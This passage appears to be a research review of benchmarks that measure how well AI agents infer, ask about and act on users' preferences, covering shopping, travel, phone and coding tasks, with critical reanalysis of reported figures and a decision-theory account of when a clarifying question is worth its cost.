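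Replacing GPT-5-nano with a larger model might not be enough, though. The reconstructed profiles, which GPT-5 wrote with access to all of a user's recordings, raised Gemini-3-Pro's score by only 2 points over the inferred preference. The profiles covered about 52% of the true preferences and were sometimes too vague to use. For a user who wanted products in reverse alphabetical order, GPT-5 wrote only that the user tends to "sort and filter results".

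The pipeline does capture some real information about each user. When Shin and colleagues replaced a user's history with that of someone with contradictory preferences, Gemini-3-Pro's score fell from 15.62% to 7.50%, about the same as with no profile.

#### What the alignment score measures

To find where the pipeline fails, Shin and colleagues also computed a *preference alignment score*. A judge model, Gemini-3-Flash, decides from the screenshots of a run whether the agent's behaviour fits the user's preference. The six models scored between 22.5% and 29.8%. Since the search succeeds about 72% of the time, the researchers conclude that most of the loss happens after the search.

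That is probably right, but the score doesn't distinguish a wrong summary from a correct one that the agent failed to use. An agent with a correct summary of the user's preference for sorting by price may still look misaligned to the judge if it fails to open the sorting menu. The differences between types of preference do suggest bad summaries. Alignment averaged 75% for the user's location and 70% for the phone model, which are plain facts, but 3.3% for product filtering and 1.7% for product sorting, which the pipeline often mistook for each other.

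For the choice between saving a product to a wish list and putting it in the cart, the search found the right recording only 5% of the time, yet alignment was 63.3%. With 20 such tasks and three models, that means the search succeeded on one task, while 38 of 60 runs were aligned. Nearly all of the aligned runs must therefore have come from tasks where the search failed. Guessing would explain most of them, since there are only two places to put a product. Shin and colleagues instead conclude that agents use this preference well once the search has found it, which can't explain runs where the search failed.

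Shin and colleagues also found that agents did much worse when a task depended on two preferences. Gemini-3-Pro solved 22.92% of the tasks with one inferred preference and 8.33% of those with two. They attribute this to the difficulty of reasoning about several constraints together. The scores also fit a simpler explanation, which is that the agent has two chances to get a preference wrong. If it has a 23% chance of getting each preference right, independently, it will get both right about 5% of the time, slightly less often than Gemini-3-Pro did.

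### What goes wrong under the oracle

In the oracle runs, agents knew what the user wanted but sometimes still couldn't get it from the website. Many misread the interface. For example, an agent asked about a "favorite" item might assume this meant the wish list or the past orders page, without checking either. Agents also repeated failed clicks or carried on as if a page had changed when it hadn't. Some found the correct information but kept re-checking pages instead of answering.

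Shin and colleagues counted the errors in a related group of runs, in which the agent worked from an inferred preference and the judge found its behaviour aligned, but the task still failed. Gemini-3-Pro had 70 such runs. It failed to stop properly in 31, got stuck in a loop in 19 and couldn't complete an action on the page in 15. The other five had other causes. GPT-5-mini failed to complete an action more often, in 36 of its 77 runs. The "other" category includes pages that repeatedly failed to load, so the tools caused a few of these failures.

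Gemini-3-Pro succeeded in 47% of its aligned runs, far below its oracle score of 83%. The oracle gives it the exact preference, while GPT-5-nano's summary may be vague or include something irrelevant from the second recording. The judge may also accept behaviour that fits the preference only loosely. The oracle score is therefore the better estimate of how well Gemini-3-Pro applies a known preference.

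The same counts weaken the paper's conclusion that a correct inference is "necessary but not sufficient" for success. Gemini-3-Pro solved 75 tasks from inferred preferences, but only 63 of those runs were aligned. In the other 12, either it reached the right result without visibly following the preference, or the judge made a mistake.

*Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that must remember both the user and the user's procedures, also tested agents that were given the correct memories. These agents answered almost every question about the memories but still made errors when they had to use a tool or produce a finished document. When an oracle gave them more information, though not tool results or complete tool calls, they answered every memory question correctly and did better on the tool and document tasks. The extra information helped most when agents had to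 turn what they knew into particular settings and objects in an application.

### Knowing a preference without acting on it

*Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) tests whether the gap remains when the agent only has to write a reply, which is easier than operating a website. It uses chat assistants that have a memory of past conversations, and tests each one in two ways on 1,000 preferences from 50 invented users. In the Know test, the user asks directly about a preference, such as "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" In the Act test, the user asks for something the preference should affect, such as a location and packing list for a spring picnic. GPT-5 compares the assistant's reply with one from the same model without memory, and the assistant passes if its own reply takes better account of the preference.

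The researchers also varied how the user revealed the preference. An *explicit* user says outright that pollen gives them hay fever. An *incidental* user asks for help with an email that happens to mention sneezing and a meeting at a tea house instead of the park. An *inferential* user never mentions an allergy, but describes watery eyes near blossoms and asks for tablets that won't cause drowsiness.

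The best of the 16 systems acted on only about two thirds of the preferences it could state. GPT-4o-mini, with all past conversations in its prompt, acted on 16.3%. Its rate rose to 54.6% with Mem0, a memory program that extracts facts from conversations and looks up the relevant ones later. Systems did worst at acting on health preferences, although they remembered them about as well as other kinds.

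Feng and colleagues then repeated the Act test for the 722 cases in which GPT-4o-mini with Mem0 had passed the Know test but failed the Act test, this time adding the original conversation to the prompt. If the assistant now passed, they called the original error a *retrieval failure*, because Mem0 had not retrieved the right conversation. If it still failed, they gave it the preference as a plain statement, such as "This user has a pollen allergy". If it then passed, they called the error a *comprehension failure*, because the assistant had the conversation but hadn't identified the preference in it. If it failed even with the plain statement, they called the error an *application failure*.

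| How the user revealed the preference | Cases | Retrieval | Comprehension | Application | Application failures per 100 remembered preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicitly | 273 | 48.7% | 34.8% | 16.5% | 4.6 |
| Incidentally | 168 | 11.3% | 69.6% | 19.0% | 10.4 |
| Inferentially | 281 | 24.9% | 60.9% | 14.2% | 7.6 |
| All | 722 | 30.7% | 53.0% | 16.2% | 6.5 |

The last column combines these shares with the number of preferences the system could state, which was 977, 309 and 523 out of 1,000 for the three ways of revealing them. Measured against the preferences the system remembered, application failures are more than twice as common in the incidental condition as in the explicit one. Feng and colleagues describe the application share as remarkably stable, but that is a share of failures. The wording of the original conversation probably doesn't explain the difference, since the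 final oracle states the preference plainly in every case. The difference may instead come from which preferences each row covers, because the system remembered far fewer incidental ones and some preferences are harder to act on than others.

The labels "retrieval" and "comprehension" can also mislead, because the system had already stated every one of these preferences correctly when the user asked. In a retrieval failure, Mem0 fails to select a known preference, such as when it brings up an allergy for a question about allergies but not for a request about a picnic. Many comprehension failures are probably similar, with the assistant failing to connect an old email about sneezing to the picnic.

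The share of errors attributed to retrieval may also be too high. Feng and colleagues reran only failed cases, and a few of these would probably have passed on a second attempt even with nothing added, but the method counts every such pass as a retrieval failure. Rerunning the test unchanged would show how many. The breakdown covers only GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, and newer models may have a different mix of errors.

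### Preferences about the agent's own behaviour

Some preferences concern how the agent deals with the user, such as whether it gives short answers or asks before sending an email. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 14 such aspects of behaviour. Its four simulated users are anonymised versions of characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and *The Office*. The agents have 83 tools for everyday tasks such as email, shopping and travel.

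At one point in each task, the agent must declare how it will behave, for example by choosing "Terse" or "Detailed", and then continue the task, so the choice and the behaviour can be scored separately. A judge model, which is not shown the declaration, rates the behaviour from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as a pass.

In the oracle condition, the agent's prompt contains the user's preferred setting and its definition. The four models, which included GPT-5.6-Sol, then declared the wrong setting in only eight of 1,344 tests. For most settings they also behaved as declared. In the tests where the agent had chosen correctly, 25 of the settings had a combined pass rate of 95%. The other five had a combined rate of 60%:

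| What the user wants | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| No reasons given for the answer ("Hide") | 38% |
| The answer first, with at most one supporting point ("Terse") | 50% |
| A separate question for each missing fact before the agent acts ("Iterative") | 61% |
| Structured questions about missing facts ("Structured") | 74% |
| A single recommendation, with no alternatives ("Low") | 77% |

In one test, the model HY4-Preview declared that it would hide its reasoning. The test software withheld the explanation that the model wrote in a separate field, but the model also gave three reasons in the reply itself, under the heading "Why that day". In another test, a user wanted a calendar entry for dropping off some prints but hadn't yet decided on a day or an arrival time. HY4-Preview declared that it would ask for missing facts one at a time, but then filled in both the day and the time without asking.

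Li and colleagues attribute these failures to the models' default habits. Without any information about the user, the models chose to show their reasoning in at least 96% of tests. Supplying the preference changed the models' declarations much more than their behaviour. In the five difficult settings, correct declarations rose from 33% without memory to 96% under the oracle, while passing replies rose only from 24% to 59%.

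Ratings also depend on how strictly the judge reads a setting. When a user asked which desk lamp to buy, HY4-Preview recommended only one, as the user wanted, but justified the choice by comparing it with a smaller lamp. The reply got the lowest rating because the rules count any mention of an alternative as a list of options. Many real users would probably have accepted it. The simulated user did complain, but Gemini-3.8-Flash played both the user and the judge. As an independent check, Claude Sonnet 5 rescored 418 tests. Its ratings correlated with the original judge's at 0.76, so the two judges agreed on the general pattern but not on every reply.

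## How much is lost when the user has not stated the preferences?

The traveller who dislikes layovers may never mention it, but would say so if the agent asked. *ADAPTARENA* did not test this, since its agents could learn about preferences only from past browsing. When the user is available and the preference stays fixed, one good question can reveal it. Even then, agents lose a lot. They often don't ask, and when researchers make them ask, they usually recover only part of the loss.

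### A user who answers only specific questions

*UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models as travel planners. Each trip has two to four parts, such as a flight, a hotel and a rental car, and the user has two to four preferences about each part. The opening request gives only the basic details of the trip.

GPT-4o plays the user. What it reveals depends on what the agent writes:

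- A specific question about something the user cares about gets one preference, in the form of a hint. A user who wants direct flights might mention a packed schedule and a wish to spend little time in transit.
- A specific question about anything else gets the reply that the user has no preference there.
- A general question, such as "Do you have any preferences for the car?", gets a request to be more specific.
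- If three turns pass without a successful question, the user volunteers a random preference.

The agent also searches a database that holds 18 options for each part of the trip. Three satisfy every preference, ten violate at least one, and five are irrelevant or absurd, such as a flight that takes 1,000 hours. The cheapest suitable option earns 1 point and the other two suitable options earn 0.8. In the main test the agent may choose only one option for each part. In an easier version it may offer several, and it receives the score of the best one.

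| Model | Preferences learned by asking | Parts with a suitable option (one choice) | Score, one choice | Score, several choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24.1% | 36.1% | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.9% | 32.8% | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26.3% | 31.8% | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Average of all 11 | 16.2% | 22.3% | 0.22 | 0.40 |

No model learned more than 30% of the preferences by asking, except Claude Sonnet 4, which learned 30.7% when it could offer several options. Qian and colleagues report that answers match all of the user's intents about 20% of the time. This figure seems to count parts of a trip, so the share of whole trips that satisfy the user is probably lower.

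An agent that threw out the five absurd options and picked one of the other 13 at random would be right 23% of the time. The average model did no better. Some models presumably did worse than chance because they searched with the wrong details and never saw the options.

Scores fell by more than 40% on average when the agent could choose only one option instead of offering several. With one choice, GPT-4o learned 27% of the preferences, counting those the user volunteered. When it could offer several options, it learned only 15%, yet its score more than doubled because it was covering the possibilities instead of finding out which one the user wanted. That may be fine for a list of suggestions, but an agent that books the trip has to pick one flight.

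These scores don't measure how much performance is lost because preferences are hidden, since *UserBench* has no oracle baseline. Claude Sonnet 4 learned the most preferences but didn't get the highest score, so some of its failures had other causes. *UserBench* also makes every fifth search fail on purpose, so the scores partly reflect tool failures. The share of preferences learned is a harsh measure, because an agent can't know in advance which topics the user cares about and gets no credit for a sensible question about the wrong one. The models tested date from mid-2025.

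### Details in the user's history and details only the user knows

Newer models still have the problem. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them on 130 tasks on a simulated iPhone with 26 apps. The agent gets a log of 3,051 of the user's past actions on the phone and can also ask the user a question. If the user says "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the log shows which restaurant is the usual one, but only the user knows the time and party size. The benchmark labels every missing detail as *inferable* from the log or *ask-only*.

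For each task, a judge model checks two kinds of criteria. Action criteria cover the required operations, such as whether a reservation exists. Personalisation criteria cover the decisions that depend on the user, such as whether the reservation is for the right restaurant and time. The agent succeeds at a task only if it meets every criterion. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Required actions | User-dependent decisions | Inferable decisions | Ask-only decisions | Tasks fully correct |
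|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.6 | 69.4 | 76.3 | 51.3 | 47.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.1 | 64.8 | 74.2 | 41.5 | 39.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 85.8 | 63.9 | 73.0 | 39.3 | 36.2 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79.6 | 55.1 | 67.5 | 21.1 | 30.0 |

The last column is the lowest for most models because, as with *ACCORD*'s perfect outcome, one mistake fails the whole task. The average task has about two action criteria and three personalisation criteria. If Claude Opus 5 passed each criterion independently at its average rate, it would pass about 29% of tasks. It passed 47.7%, probably because its errors clustered in the harder tasks.

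The 91.6% figure is an average over criteria, while 47.7% is the share of tasks completed perfectly. These figures would differ even if the agent's mistakes had nothing to do with the user, so the 44-point gap doesn't measure how much is lost when preferences are unstated.

The more informative ask-only column shows that Claude Opus 5 requested only 44% of the details it could get only by asking, and Kimi K3 requested 16%. Kimi K3 still got 39% of these decisions right, so it must have guessed many of them, even though the designers tried to choose values that differ from the app's defaults.

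Ning and colleagues read failed runs to see how this happens. Sometimes the agent recognises that a detail is missing and guesses. Qwen3.8-27B often mentioned in its written reasoning that it could ask, but guessed anyway. In other runs the agent never treats the detail as a decision. One agent, asked to book a round trip but given no dates, left the dates that the app had already filled in.

Agents asked 2.3 times as many questions when the user's usual choice was unavailable, and every agent did better on ask-only decisions in those cases. Only 13 tasks test this, but the result makes sense because an agent can see on the screen that a restaurant is fully booked, while nothing there alerts it that the party size is unknown.

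Giving an agent more information about the user can even lead it to ask fewer useful questions. Qwen3.8-27B's score on decisions that could be inferred from the user's log rose from 35% with no history to 63% with the 50 most relevant events. But the share of details it requested, among those it could learn only by asking, fell from 34% with no history to 21% with the whole log. The agent presumably relied on past behaviour for details that the log didn't contain.

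#### Making the agent ask first

Ning and colleagues then added a step before each task in which the agent had to look for details it couldn't determine from the log and ask about them. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 39.2% to 53.8%, and its score on ask-only decisions nearly doubled, from 41.5% to 82.0%. Its scores on actions and inferable decisions barely changed. Since nothing else about the tasks had changed, not asking accounted for at least 14.6 percentage points of its original failure rate.

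The drawback was many unnecessary questions. The share of Claude Sonnet 5's questions that obtained a new ask-only detail fell from 60% to 43%. Given the number of such details in the benchmark, this means unnecessary questions rose from about 0.15 to about one per task. Whether that is acceptable depends on the task. Most people would accept one unnecessary question before the agent books a flight, but not before it sends each text message.

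### How much of the loss does asking recover?

Measuring this loss requires adding a condition in which the agent asks no questions to the usual two. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran all three on 500 software problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports and feature requests from public code projects. The missing details are mostly technical, such as an error message or the behaviour the user expected, so they are only partly preferences. But the agent is in a similar position, because the person who reported the problem knows something the agent needs.

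- **Full:** the agent gets the original report.
- **Hidden:** the agent gets a vague summary by GPT-4o and can't ask anything.
- **Interaction:** the agent gets the summary and must ask questions. GPT-4o plays the user, with access to the full report and to the names of the files that need changing.

With questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its Full score. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80%, DeepSeek-v2 reached 59% and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%.

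It is easy to misread these figures as shares of the lost performance, and the paper itself describes the 80% both ways. Suppose an agent solves 50% of the problems with the full report, 40% with the summary and 45% when it can ask. It has reached 90% of its Full score but recovered only half of what it lost. The share of the loss recovered is

(S(asking) − S(hidden)) / (S(full) − S(hidden)).

The paper also reports that asking improved scores by up to 74% over the Hidden condition, which sets an upper limit on this share. An agent that scores 100 with the full report and 80 with questions must have scored at least 80/1.74 = 46 without them, so asking recovered at most 34 of the 54 points it had lost, or 63%. The same calculation gives the following upper limits for the other models.

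| Model | Score with questions, as a share of Full | Share of the loss recovered, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 | 80% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 59% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54% | 33% |

Asking users for their preferences recovered at most about three quarters of the loss for the best model and a third for the weakest. The true share is lower for any model that gained less than 74%.

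The quality of the questions explains some of the difference. Llama 3.1 70B asked things like whether any workarounds existed, which the user often couldn't answer. The Claude Sonnet models read the code first and then asked about four questions, mostly about behaviour they couldn't learn from the code. Qwen 3 Coder asked six and got slightly more information out of the user, but it sometimes ignored what it had learned, searching for the files to change even after the user had named them. It solved fewer problems when it had asked for the file names (52%) than when it hadn't (55%), although the problems in the two groups may have differed in difficulty.

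The results above are for agents that had to ask questions. In a separate test, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave each agent either the full report or the summary and told it that it could ask questions if anything was unclear. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask on 44% of the summaries, Claude Sonnet 3.5 on 81%, and Qwen 3 Coder on all of them. A much stronger instruction to ask cut Claude Sonnet 4's misses to 18%, and the model asked unnecessary questions on only 3% of the full reports. The stronger instruction had no effect on Qwen 3 Coder. Llama 3.1 70B asked questions on 93% of the full reports, which needed none.

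### Faulty requests

A request can also be wrong or garbled. *DRIFT-BENCH* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) took tasks that models could usually solve and damaged the requests by obscuring the user's goal (*intention*), adding a false assumption (*premise*), removing or altering a specific value (*parameter*), or making the wording ambiguous (*expression*). Some tasks involve an operating system or a database, which the agent can inspect. Others involve online services, where the agent sees only the replies to its calls.

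When agents asked no questions, scores fell by an average of 41–50% on the system and database tasks, depending on the fault, and by 13–34% on the service tasks. These are relative losses, so a fall from 90% to 45% counts as 50%. The average over both kinds of task is about 33%, so the paper's headline figure of about 40% fits the system and database tasks better.

Some of the loss may be unavoidable. If the damaged request asks for orders from May instead of June, the agent cannot tell that the month is wrong and has no reason to ask. It is fair to blame the agent only when the request is visibly incomplete or conflicts with something the agent can check.

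Letting the agents ask questions helped on the system and database tasks. The table averages the scores of six of the seven models, leaving out GPT-5.2 because the paper gives two conflicting sets of scores for it.

| Fault | Original request | Faulty request, no questions | Faulty request, questions allowed | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter | 83.0% | 40.3% | 59.4% | 45% |
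| Expression | 83.0% | 45.3% | 60.3% | 40% |
| Premise | 83.0% | 48.6% | 58.2% | 28% |
| Intention | 83.0% | 47.3% | 56.6% | 26% |

A missing value is probably the easiest to repair because the agent can tell what to ask for. The figure for intention depends heavily on Llama-4, which did slightly better when it could ask questions about the faulty request (59.3%) than when it had the original request (57.7%). Without Llama-4, the share recovered for intention falls to 15%.

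#### When asking makes things worse

On the service tasks, letting agents ask questions lowered success for every type of fault, by as much as 25 points on average for ambiguous wording. Bao and colleagues found two reasons in the transcripts. After switching to the format for questions, agents sometimes produced badly formed tool calls, even for tools they had used correctly before. They also tended to give up too early. When a service returned a confusing technical message, they treated it as a problem with the user's request and stopped, when they might otherwise have tried another call.

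Neither reason shows that the answers themselves did harm. A better question format might remove much of the first problem. The second problem is a mistake about where the uncertainty comes from, since the user can't explain a service's error message.

Agents also acted too soon on the system and database tasks. Bao and colleagues counted how often an agent with access to a high-risk tool either avoided using it or asked an effective question first. This happened in nearly 60% of the tasks with intention faults but only about 29% of those with premise or parameter faults. In the other 71% or so of the premise and parameter tasks, the agent took the risky action based on a false assumption or a missing value.

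Success also varied with the user's behavior, averaging 70% with simulated users who were hurried and impulsive and 57% with those who avoided giving details. Tests with a cooperative simulator probably overestimate how much of the lost success an agent could recover by asking real users.

### When is a question worth its cost?

An agent that asks about everything is tiresome, and one that never asks is often wrong. Decision theory gives a way to choose between asking and acting. The *expected value of perfect information* (EVPI) is how much better off the agent would be, on average, if it learned the truth before choosing:

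EVPI = E[max U] − max E[U].

U is how good the outcome is for the user, and E is an average over everything the user might want, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each possibility is. In the first term, the agent learns what the user wants and then picks the best action for that case. In the second, it has to pick a single action without learning this and accept the average result.

Suppose an agent can book a hotel by the park or one by the station, and it assigns a 60% probability to the user wanting the park hotel. The right hotel is worth 1 and the wrong one is worth 0. If the agent books now, its best choice is the park hotel, with an expected value of 0.6. If it asks first and gets a reliable answer, it books the right hotel, so the expected value is 1. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the difference, 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

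The agent should ask when the inconvenience to the user is less than 0.4 on the same scale. The inconvenience of a quick message might be 0.05, leaving a net gain of 0.35. If the user is giving a talk and has asked not to be disturbed, the inconvenience could well exceed 0.4, and the agent should book the park hotel without asking.

The agent's uncertainty alone doesn't decide the matter. In each row below, the agent is still 60% sure and the question still costs 0.05.

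| Situation | Expected value if it books now | Expected value if it asks | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong hotel is worthless and the booking is final | 0.60 | 0.95 | Ask |
| The wrong hotel is nearly as good, worth 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.95 | Book |
| The wrong hotel is worthless, but the user can correct the booking at a cost of 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.95 | Book |
| The booking is final, but the user's answer is right only 60% of the time | 0.60 | 0.55 | Book |

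In the last row, the answer is no more reliable than the agent's own guess, so it can't improve the decision. EVPI is therefore the most any question could be worth, and a vague answer is worth less.

Agents that ask questions until they are certain enough miss these differences, because a question can remove a lot of uncertainty about something that hardly matters. *Value of Information* (2026) proposes instead that the agent estimate the net value of each possible question, ask the best one, and act as soon as no question is worth asking.

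### Tests of the rule

*Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) applies EVPI to tool calls. The agent lists the calls that could fulfil the request (two calls if two hotels fit) and gives each a probability. The value of a question is the expected rise in the probability of the best candidate once the user answers, which is again 0.4 in the hotel example. The agent subtracts a penalty if it has already asked about the same item. It stops asking when the best net value falls below a set fraction of the leading candidate's probability.

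They tested it on 716 tasks in areas such as travel booking, stock trading and document editing. They created the ambiguous requests by removing up to three arguments from successful tool calls and having GPT-4o write requests that left them out. On the ambiguous tasks, their agent achieved 7–39% higher coverage than prompting and other methods based on uncertainty, while asking 1.5 to 2.7 times fewer questions.

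The method simplifies the theory in ways that matter for preferences. It treats every wrong call as equally bad, so booking a slightly worse hotel counts the same as booking a useless one. It applies no penalty to the first question about any item, which ignores the user's time. It also considers only the fields of the available tools, so if the hotel search has no field for noise, the agent won't work out that it should ask a light sleeper about noise. The test doesn't expose this last weakness, because every missing detail in it came from a tool's own arguments.

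In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) used a fuller version of the rule. A language model proposes several descriptions of what the user might want and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. The agent then simulates the user's answer to a possible question, updates the weights, and estimates how good its next action would be. It compares that estimate with the value of acting at once, which takes into account the chance that the user will correct it afterwards.

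On household planning tasks, this agent satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences, against 44% for a model trained to ask questions. It also asked roughly a fifth as many questions. An agent that always asked did about 6 points worse, so the extra questions were unhelpful as well as annoying. In a separate question-answering test, when users could easily correct an answer, the agent often found no benefit in asking first, as in the hotel example.

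Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning models, by contrast, asked fewer questions as they reasoned more. This fits the runs in *iPrefBench* where Qwen3.8-27B considered asking but then reasoned its way to a guess. More reasoning can make a guess look better supported without adding any information about the user.

### Training agents to ask

The rule takes extra computation at every step, so another approach is to train the model to judge when to ask. Suri and colleagues did this with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different responses and the better-rated ones become more likely. They weighted the ratings by their measure of uncertainty. They tested the method on When2Call, which measures whether a model can tell when to call a tool and when to do something else, such as ask for a missing detail. Accuracy rose from 36.5% to 65.2% for a model with 3 billion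 parameters and from 36.7% to 62.9% for one with 7 billion.

Those are large gains, but the trained models still chose wrongly more than a third of the time. When2Call scores only the decision, so the result doesn't show how many more tasks the models would complete for a user who had left something out.

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) trains a model to ask questions by rewarding each one according to how much the answer raises the estimated probability of the user's true goal. The model learns to ask informative questions, but it gets the same reward whether the missing detail would ruin a trip or barely affect it. *CLEAT* (2026) instead trains the model on paired outcomes of the task, which ties the reward more closely to whether the question helped.

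## What happens when preferences change, cannot be met or are not yet formed?

An oracle baseline needs a complete list of the user's preferences before the task starts. The traveller who dislikes layovers could supply one, because the dislike exists whether or not the agent asks about it. But someone buying hiking boots for the first time may have no view on lug depth (the depth of the tread), because they don't know that it affects which terrain they can walk on safely. This buyer can't answer a question about it, and an oracle built from what they know now would leave it out. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) use this example in *Beyond expert users* to argue that agents should help users form preferences, not just ask about them.

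### What "full knowledge" could mean

Full knowledge of a user's preferences could mean knowing everything the user can state at the start. An agent with that knowledge could still buy boots that are dangerous on the user's favourite trail.

It could also mean everything the user would recognise as right on seeing it. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverLLM*, model this as a set of preferences that grows during the conversation. If Iₜ is the set that the user has formed by turn t, then

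Iₜ₊₁ = Iₜ ∪ {refinements of Iₜ that the agent's reply shows or specifically asks about}.

For example, a user who wants a poem about an animal reads a draft about a dog and realises that they want the poem to be about a pet. Only then can they discover that they want it to be about a cat. The user can state only the preferences already in Iₜ, so they could not answer an open question such as "What type of pet?", but a draft about a cat would show them what they want. The oracle's list contains the preferences the user would eventually form. Researchers have this list from the start of a simulation because they wrote it, but with a real user they would have to show the options before asking.

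Kim and colleagues distinguish this *discovery* from *construction*, in which the user starts with no preference and the agent's suggestions help shape one. In that case there is no list of preferences to supply. A buyer who sees light trail shoes first might end up with different preferences from one who sees leather boots first, and both might be happy. Full knowledge would then have to include how the user would react to each way of presenting the options, and the tester would need another standard, such as satisfaction a month later, to decide which purchase was better.

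Benchmarks with a correct answer avoid this problem by fixing the preferences in advance and controlling when the user becomes aware of them.

### Four kinds of preference

*ACCORD* has 100 shopping scenarios and 100 travel scenarios. The shopping agent searches a simulated store with more than a million products. The travel agent makes two to four bookings, choosing from about 14 options for each, in tasks adapted from *UserBench*. Shopping scenarios have about 5 preferences on average and travel scenarios about 11. They come in four kinds, all of which appear in a scenario about buying protein powder:

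- **Withheld:** the powder must be dairy-free. The simulated user reveals this only if the agent asks.
- **Flexible:** the user would like a powder without genetically modified ingredients, but the scorer still gives 0.4 to one that has them. The user admits to being flexible only when the agent reports difficulty.
- **Unachievable:** the user wants strawberry, which is unavailable, and would settle for vanilla. They mention vanilla only after the agent tells them that strawberry is unavailable. Vanilla then gets full marks.
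- **Triggered:** the user would want the 19-serving pack but hasn't thought about sizes. They ask for it only after the agent mentions that exact size, and they deflect general questions.

The researchers tested five models, all released by the end of 2025. A run counts as completed if the agent buys or books something within 50 steps and 20 turns of dialogue.

| Model | Shopping: completed | Shopping: all preferences met | Travel: completed | Travel: all preferences met |
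|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72.0% | 17.0% | 95.7% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.0% | 20.0% | 100.0% | 13.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 91.3% | 15.7% | 91.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 95.0% | 25.0% | 98.0% | 6.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 25.7% | 100.0% | 21.0% |

Nine of the ten completion rates are above 90%, but no model met every preference in much more than a quarter of its runs. Agents probably do worse on travel partly because a trip has more than twice as many preferences to meet.

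It is unclear how many runs these figures cover. The paper's text describes one run per scenario, while the caption of its results table describes three. Most of the percentages are whole numbers, which fits one run of 100 scenarios, but a figure such as 91.3% doesn't. With one run per scenario, a rate of 25% has a standard error of about 4 points, so the differences between the best models could be due to chance.

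The next table gives the average score for each kind of preference in completed runs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Withheld | Flexible | Unachievable | Triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Shopping* | | | | |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.23 |
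| *Travel* | | | | |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.65 |

In shopping, triggered preferences were the hardest for every model, although the scenarios contain only about 35 of them in total. The researchers say the same of travel, but only Llama did clearly worse on triggered preferences there. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse on unachievable ones, and GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 did about equally badly on both kinds.

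Scenario design may explain part of this difference. In travel, each unachievable preference comes with a decoy that satisfies everything except the user's fallback. An agent that never learns the fallback can easily book the decoy. The shopping scenarios have no decoys, so an agent that finds no strawberry powder might buy vanilla without discussing it with the user.

An agent can score well on withheld preferences without asking good questions. DeepSeek-V3.2 sent the user no messages in more than half of its completed shopping runs, yet it scored 0.71 on these preferences, presumably because many products satisfy them by default. Scores on flexible preferences are also inflated, because an unmet preference still earns partial credit, between 0.3 and 0.7 in travel. If that credit averages 0.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 met about 86% of flexible travel preferences, roughly the same as its 88% for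 withheld ones.

Some of the difficulty with triggered preferences comes from the simulator. When the agent mentioned the detail that should trigger a preference, the simulated user failed to react in 22% of shopping tests and 25% of travel tests. The rule for when users reveal these preferences can also be unrealistic. One travel scenario treats a refusal to fly with United, Alaska or American as a triggered preference, and the user is supposed to deflect if the agent asks about airlines. A real traveller with such a strong view would surely mention it when asked.

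#### Prompting agents to consider their uncertainty

The researchers also tried a prompt called *UncReAct*, which required the agent to declare before each step whether it was uncertain about a relevant preference. If it was, it had to message the user. Otherwise, it had to use a tool.

This made the weaker models worse. They kept asking questions until they ran out of turns. Llama's completion rate on travel tasks fell from 96% to 23%, and DeepSeek-V3.2's fell from 100% to 57%. With unfinished tasks counted as 0, the GPT and Claude models' scores changed by only −0.02 to +0.03.

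The paper says the prompt brought no improvement because it generally didn't change how agents behaved. That doesn't fit Claude Sonnet 4.5, which sent an average of 7.5 messages per completed travel task with the prompt and 4.5 without it. Yet its scores on withheld and unachievable preferences stayed exactly the same, and its score on triggered ones rose by less than 0.01. Extra messages do little to help unless they tell the user something new or bring up the right option.

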